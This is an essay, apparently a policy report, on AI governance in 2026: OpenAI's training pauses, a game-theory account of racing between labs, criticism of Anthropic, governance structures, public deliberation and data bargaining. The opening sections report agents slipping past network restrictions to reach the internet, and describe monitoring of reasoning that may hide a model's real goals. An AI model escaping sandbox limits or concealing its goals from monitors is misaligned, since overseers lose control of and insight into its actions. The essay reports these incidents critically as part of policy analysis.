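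According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

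Part of the monitoring relies on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always reveal the models' real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the risk.

In the second incident, on September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1.

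OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants these documents eventually to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models are harder to assess. In November it set out rules for three stages: research, use inside the company and public release. Frontier training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

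OpenAI was better at responding to problems than at anticipating them. Before August it had not monitored all training that used tools, and a month after it tightened its network controls, another agent got past them. But both times it stopped expensive work and told the public why. Its record of involving outsiders is much weaker. Hugging Face was harmed by tests it had no say in, and in August OpenAI said only that it intended to involve outside organisations.

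The pauses were also short, together lasting about a sixth of the five-month lead Anthropic had held over OpenAI in hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra to the public within a month of announcing the August pause. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop for a few weeks to repair a known fault, but they give little reason to expect it to stop for a year because of a danger that nobody can yet measure.

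### Why neither company wants to stop alone

Suppose two companies share a market that yields $20 billion of profit a year. If both continue at full speed or both slow down, each gets $10 billion. If only one continues, it gets $16 billion and the other $4 billion. Each company that continues also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected cost of $3 billion to itself and $3 billion to the other. After subtracting those costs, the profits in billions are:

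| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A continues** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and earn $4 billion each, although both would prefer the $10 billion they could have had by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or badly informed.

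The next table shows how A's best choice changes with the payoffs. In each pair, the first number is A's profit if it slows down and the second is its profit if it continues.

| Change | If B slows down | If B continues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 13 | 1 or 4 | Both continue |
| A rule fines any company that continues $5 billion | 10 or 8 | 1 or −1 | Both slow down |
| Customers pay $4 billion more to any company that slows down | 14 or 13 | 5 or 4 | Both slow down |
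| Lawsuits cost a company that continues alone $4 billion | 10 or 9 | 1 or 4 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Each company that continues costs both $7 billion, not $3 billion | 10 or 9 | −3 or −4 | Both slow down |

The fine works only if a regulator can catch cheating. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion. A rule covering only two companies would do little about a third, which is why developers also want agreements among states.

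Customers may reward some kinds of caution. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't break into other companies' systems, because it could be liable for the damage. It has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a worldwide disaster, since it would get nearly the same protection if only other banks paid.

In the lawsuit case, a company will slow down if it trusts its competitor to do the same, so a voluntary agreement with good inspections might be enough. This case is plausible because people have begun to sue AI companies over models that escaped control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers prove their safeguards at a series of shared thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It did not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety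 checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). If the payoffs are those of the original dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking such an agreement. Competitors that jointly delay their products may also violate competition law, a problem that a government rule would avoid.

Repetition can also give A a reason to keep its word. Suppose B slows down as long as A does, but never again after A cheats. Cheating then gains A $3 billion once and loses it $6 billion in every later year, so A should keep its word if the chance of the race lasting another year is always above one in three. This incentive disappears if A believes automating AI research would put it permanently ahead, because B could no longer retaliate.

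The companies' statements fit the dilemma fairly well. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that several of their chief executives called for a slowdown in September. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier that no company could slow down without regulation. Such statements are easy to make, however, so the companies' lobbying on bills is a better test of whether they want a rule that binds everyone.

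### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

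More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible. Some signers have founded AI companies. Such a mixed group can agree that Anthropic should not dominate AI, but is unlikely to agree on how fast anyone else should build it.

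The accusation about self-improving AI is the strongest. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic warns the public about the same process that it presents to investors as a core advantage. The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced its policy change in a long public post. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

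Anthropic says in its defence that it wants a "race to the top", in which careful companies succeed and others copy them. It can claim some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. But competitors can just as easily copy a weaker promise.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei argued that if one company stopped development, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if all democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted democracies to deny those countries advanced chips and use the time gained to develop AI more carefully.

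The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI gives this argument some support. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, OpenAI would probably have reached the same hacking ability by September, a delay of less than five months. That assumes OpenAI would have worked just as fast without Anthropic to catch up with. If Anthropic's progress makes its competitors hurry, the delay would have been longer. Every leading developer can also use the same argument, and when all of them do, they end up in the worse outcome of the two-company example.

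Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer accept its defence. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Mowshowitz is less severe. He credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and having a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks that even the best available company may not be good enough.

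### Owners, boards and trusts

In the same essay, Amodei called AI companies a danger and wanted closer scrutiny of how they are governed. His company, Anthropic, has since become harder to restrain. Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by late November. At the November value, a pause that lowered the share price by 10% would cost shareholders, including employees, about $100 billion.

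Outside shareholders cannot force the founders to keep going, because the founders control most of the votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit and may accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they have the least reason to do so because they gain the most from higher profits.

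Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's board, is meant to provide a stronger check. Its trustees own no shares in the company. Under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trust therefore had an opportunity to object when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the change went ahead. The trustees may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing, but the episode gives outsiders no evidence that the trustees would stop the company when it mattered.

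OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. When this arrangement began, the foundation's and company's boards had nearly the same members, so one was less likely to overrule the other. In November 2023, an earlier nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A board's legal powers are much weaker in practice if employees, whose shares lose value in a pause, can leave together.

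Anthropic's seven founders have also tried to reduce their own interest in profit by pledging to give away 80% of their wealth, Amodei wrote in the essay. A founder with $10 billion of shares would keep $2 billion. If a pause halved the share price, she would personally lose $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the causes she supports would lose the other $4 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish motive to continue, but a founder who expects to do a great deal of good with the money may regret the charities' loss more than her own. The pledge also doesn't cover the founders' votes, and they would still choose which causes to fund.

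## Public deliberation: consultations, petitions and international talks

Most people whose lives AI will change have no vote in an AI company, so they can influence its decisions only if they are consulted or speak up. OpenAI has invited comments on its policy ideas, randomly selected citizens have discussed AI in Switzerland and the United States, and governments have held talks in Geneva, Paris and Bridgetown. None of this has forced a company or a government to change its plans, and the groups that best represented the public had the least power over frontier models.

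### What deliberation needs

Suppose a town council holds a public meeting about a proposed data centre. Residents can judge the plan only if they know how much water and electricity it will use. The people who live next to the site need to take part, not just builders and local businesses. The meeting has to happen before the council signs the contract. Afterwards, the council has to follow the residents' advice or explain publicly why it won't, because otherwise it can ignore them without consequence.

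Public deliberation about AI needs four things: access to information, participants who represent the people affected, discussion before the decision is made, and a duty to answer or act. That duty is the hardest to get because it takes some control away from whoever organises the discussion. American law imposes it on federal agencies, which usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to the important ones. A court can cancel the rule if they don't. AI companies have no such duty when they decide to train or release a model.

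### OpenAI's 400 responses

In April 2026 OpenAI published its ideas on industrial policy, including a public wealth fund and a shift of taxes from labour to capital. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the paper was 13 pages long and meant to start a conversation. OpenAI invited comments by email and planned discussions at a new workshop in Washington. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

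OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June 9. It then closed the inbox and said it was reviewing potential grant recipients. It did not publish the responses with that announcement or say what it would change because of them.

The timing was good because Congress had not yet voted on any of the ideas. But most people who write to a company about tax policy are probably researchers, lobbyists and enthusiasts, and a call-centre worker whose job is at risk may never have heard of the inbox. The grants were for work that builds on OpenAI's ideas or related ones, so they gave researchers little reason to argue that the ideas were wrong.

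Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treated OpenAI's paper as advertising. That is a little harsh, because publishing early ideas also exposes them to criticism. The more serious problem is that OpenAI mainly wanted views on what governments should do about AI, not on its own decisions, such as when to train a stronger model. The public learned of the company's two training pauses only after it had decided on them.

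### A petition for a public veto

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

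A petition involves hardly any deliberation, because people who disagree with it have no way to record their reasons. But this petition came before the decision it addresses, and its second condition would give the public something close to a veto.

The signers don't explain how anyone would measure public support. If 70% of Americans and 40% of Indians approved, only 46% of the two populations together would approve, because India has about four times as many people. The result would therefore depend on whose votes count, and also on how well people understood the question. Americans in Korinek and colleagues' survey disagreed widely even about whether AI saves time.

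Scientific consensus raises a similar difficulty. If it means that nearly all researchers agree, a small group of sceptics could keep the ban in place for decades. Someone would have to set any lower threshold, and that should not be a developer. An international body could apply both conditions, but governments would first have to create it and give it power over companies.

Governments have been slow to act on such requests. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked for an international agreement on unacceptable risks by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people supported the petition, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. In late November 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to begin talks.

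### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids one weakness of petitions by inviting people at random. Participants study a subject together and agree on recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, run by a centre at the technical university in Lausanne. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Forty citizens took part, and the organisers surveyed 734 residents beforehand.

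The assembly made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control over AI. The organisers call the report a compass for policymakers, who do not have to adopt the proposals.

Forty people can reflect a population's main opinions fairly well but can easily leave out a small group. If translators and call-centre workers made up 2% of the population, a purely random assembly of 40 would have a 45% chance of including none of them (0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45). Organisers could reserve seats for people whose jobs are most at risk, but they would have to decide which jobs those are. People who agree to spend their weekends discussing AI are also likely to be more interested in politics than those who decline.

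An assembly is more likely to change something when the institution making the decision asks for its advice. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington state asked 29 randomly selected residents how its administration should use AI. They worked about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The county can put their recommendations into practice without anyone else's permission, but it has no say over how OpenAI trains its models or who gets to use Mythos.

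Even a president's promise may not protect citizens' proposals from being rejected or weakened. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly selected French citizens drafted 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government rejected some and weakened many others. A written duty to answer each proposal would have made these changes harder to present as minor, though it would not have forced him to adopt the proposals.

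In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments. Independence would protect its members from pressure but leave them without courts or police to enforce a decision. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to agree in advance to carry out the assembly's decisions. Neither has much reason to do so unless it expects the other to comply.

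The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom. Because it would be permanent, the assembly could ask ministers a year later what they had done about its recommendations.

### Talks in Geneva, Paris and Bridgetown

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met for two days in Geneva. A new UN scientific panel presented a preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities, which gave countries with few AI experts the same evidence as everyone else. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety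 Framework* (2026).

The talks Macron hosted in Paris on November 9 were much smaller. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers of the resulting Paris Call. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. China, the United States, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

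The signers agreed to develop common ways to test frontier models, warn one another about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers also promised to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training. The weakest promise is that developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The public's only role under the agreement is to read any test results the signers publish.

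UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks at a UN-Barbados summit in Bridgetown on November 23. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline.

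Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small countries to have power over AI models as well as a voice. She agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make that power a condition of buying the model. The June export order had cut off Fable's users in Barbados, but Barbados had no comparable power over an American model. A small country has little leverage alone because a supplier would lose little business by refusing its terms, but the Caribbean countries could make the demand together.

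For stronger enforcement, Macron suggested that countries let companies sell there only if they accept the Paris Call's principles. A developer that earned 30% of its revenue in countries with such a rule would probably sign. But signing would not require it to change much until the principles contain specific limits.

The table applies the four tests to each of these efforts.

| Effort | Access to information | Represents those affected | Before the decision | Duty to answer or act |
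|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consultation | The company's ideas, not its internal plans | Weak: anyone who chose to write | Yes for new laws, no for OpenAI's own plans | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Very little | Weak: anyone who chose to sign | Yes | None yet; it would give the public a veto |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | Probably good on general questions | Good, except for small groups | Not tied to a particular decision | None |
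| Snohomish County assembly | Probably good on the county's own plans | Good within the county | Yes for future uses | Advice only |
| Paris Call | Good for signers, partial for the public | Weak: mainly governments and companies | Before common rules, after many risky models | Voluntary promises |
| UN dialogue and proposed framework | A shared scientific report | Broad, but mostly through governments | Before common rules, after many risky models | None yet |

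### The case for openness

People are more likely to accept a decision that leaves them worse off if they had a fair chance to influence it. If nobody consults them early on, they may use their last opportunity to refuse, as American voters did with data centres in November. A company might therefore save time by consulting people earlier, although voters who fully understood a project might still reject it.

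People affected by AI also know things that developers don't. The UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A nurse in Port-au-Prince would recognise a dangerous medical answer in Haitian Creole that a tester who speaks only English would miss.

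In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies' predictions keep the public out of decisions about superintelligence. AI executives say that superintelligence is inevitable and that it could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. If people believe both claims, O'Sullivan argues, the only question left is which experts should build it, and the executives are ready to answer that. Public debate starts to seem like a luxury, and it seems naive to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

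He replies that these are choices about values, which people can discuss without understanding the technology. Voters debate transport policy without knowing how an engine works, and they could likewise decide whether the police should use facial recognition. He suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over such local uses, and mentions international limits on the most dangerous research.

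In his essay, he treats superintelligence as a speculative story that distracts from present harm, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. This view is harder to defend now that models beat the best human experts at some tasks. But his main argument does not depend on slow progress, because who decides whether to build superintelligence matters even more if it is close.

He also overstates how much warnings of catastrophe silence people. Hinton, Bengio and the other signers of the Statement on Superintelligence take the danger very seriously, and they respond by demanding public consent. The harmful claim is that superhuman AI is inevitable. One company may be right that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, but this doesn't mean that governments couldn't stop all of them together. When executives treat their rivals' persistence as proof that development can't be stopped, they present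 a political choice as unavoidable.

### Secrets, delays and rivals

Some information is too dangerous to publish. For example, an open meeting about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would have helped attackers. But the public does not need the mathematics to discuss whether a security agency may privately ask companies to pause their research, or how long they may keep a weakness secret.

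Governments could use the same division more generally. Citizens and legislators would debate the goals in public, such as how many months defenders should get to repair their systems before everyone can use a new hacking ability. Independent testers would see the confidential details, check whether a model met the rule and publish their conclusion. The Paris Call is a step in this direction because its signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations.

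This works only if the company doesn't decide what counts as sensitive, since it could apply the label to anything embarrassing. A court or a parliamentary committee with access to the full results would be a better judge. It would need its own technical staff to avoid relying on the company's explanation of the results.

A more practical objection is that assemblies are slow. If an assembly took nine months from the first invitation to the final report, and developers released a new model every two months, four newer models would be out before it reported. An assembly is therefore a poor way to approve individual releases. It is better suited to rules that should last for years, such as who may use restricted models and what reasons a developer owes to those it refuses. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly asks which questions suit an assembly.

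Organised interests can also take over an open process. If 100 of the 400 people who comment on a rule work for companies that would gain from it, those companies supply a quarter of the comments and probably most of the long, detailed ones. Choosing participants at random makes this much harder, but whoever picks the experts who brief them can still influence the result. Organisers could let opposing groups each nominate some of the experts, and could publish everything participants read.

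The hardest problem for public deliberation is competitors who don't wait. A country that pauses frontier training for a year to deliberate could lose its lead to one that continues. This is a strong objection to a long pause in one country, but it is much weaker against a month of public hearings on a rule, and it hardly applies to questions such as how to tax the profits from AI. Countries can also deliberate while development continues, though their decision may then come too late.

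A long pause would require the rivals to take part, which is why the missing American and Chinese signatures in Paris matter so much. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that earned trust because governments held them to account. Those industries show that countries can agree on safety rules while their companies compete. But an AI developer that skips a safety test might gain a lasting lead, while an airline gains little from an unsafe plane once passengers hear about it.

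### Bargaining over data

Participants in all these discussions depend on someone else to listen. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose giving people bargaining power through information they can withhold. Developers need text, images, scientific data and records of how people use their products. The people who produce this information would form organisations to negotiate over it, much as a union negotiates over work.

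Anyone who has information can copy it at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright and secrecy have kept some prices up. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI weakens this protection, because a model can extract the useful facts and ideas from a work without reproducing its text. More of the value then goes to those with enough money and computing power to exploit the information. They warn that journalists and scientists will produce less, or keep more of it secret.

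Individuals can't solve this alone. Suppose the archives of 10,000 journalists are together worth $50 million a year to a developer. Because the archives overlap so much, the developer would be only $100 a year worse off without one of them.

| How journalists negotiate | What the developer loses if talks fail | Payment if the two sides split that loss equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | $100 per journalist | $50 each, or $0.5 million in total |
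| All together | $50 million | $2,500 each, or $25 million in total |
| 7,000 together, while 3,000 sell separately | $5 million | About $357 for each member, or $2.5 million in total |

The last row shows the case where the other 3,000 archives would give the developer 90% of the value. A coalition can lose most of its power when a minority stays out, so it needs nearly everyone to join or a law that covers the whole profession.

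Payment may matter less than the other terms Vincent and colleagues want the organisations to negotiate, which are limits on how developers use the information and requirements to report that use. Doctors' and patients' groups could license medical records for research but prohibit their use in setting insurance prices. A developer could refuse these terms, but it would then have to do without the data, so negotiating for the data would require it to answer the organisations' demands.

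Competition law is the biggest legal obstacle to joint bargaining. When independent sellers agree on a price, authorities may treat them as an illegal cartel, even if the buyer is far more powerful than all of them combined. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask the authorities to publish rules that make such bargaining clearly legal. Producers also have to stop developers from copying the information from the web. Both sides need better methods for estimating how much a dataset improves a model, since otherwise neither can tell whether an offer is fair.

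The researchers consider strict regulation and open models as alternatives to their own plan, and find both insufficient. They expect AI companies to use their political influence against strict regulation, and governments to struggle to coordinate it across borders. Open models would give more people access, but the best closed models may stay ahead, and people with more money could still do more with an open model. The researchers may be too pessimistic about regulation, since their own plan needs governments to change competition rules and enforce producers' rights.

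Bargaining groups could become too powerful themselves, a risk the paper mentions only briefly. An organisation that controlled most medical data could charge a price that OpenAI and Google can easily pay but small developers can't afford. The plan might then concentrate the AI industry further. Lower prices for small firms would help, as would the paper's suggestion of free licences for everyone except market leaders.

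Developers already have models trained on years of copied text, and negotiation cannot undo that training. They also depend less on human data in mathematics and programming, where computers can grade a model's attempts. Collective bargaining over data would therefore be weakest in the fields where AI has become superhuman. It looks more promising for new or private information, such as today's news, recent medical records or recordings of skilled employees at work, because developers cannot get these from an old copy of the web.
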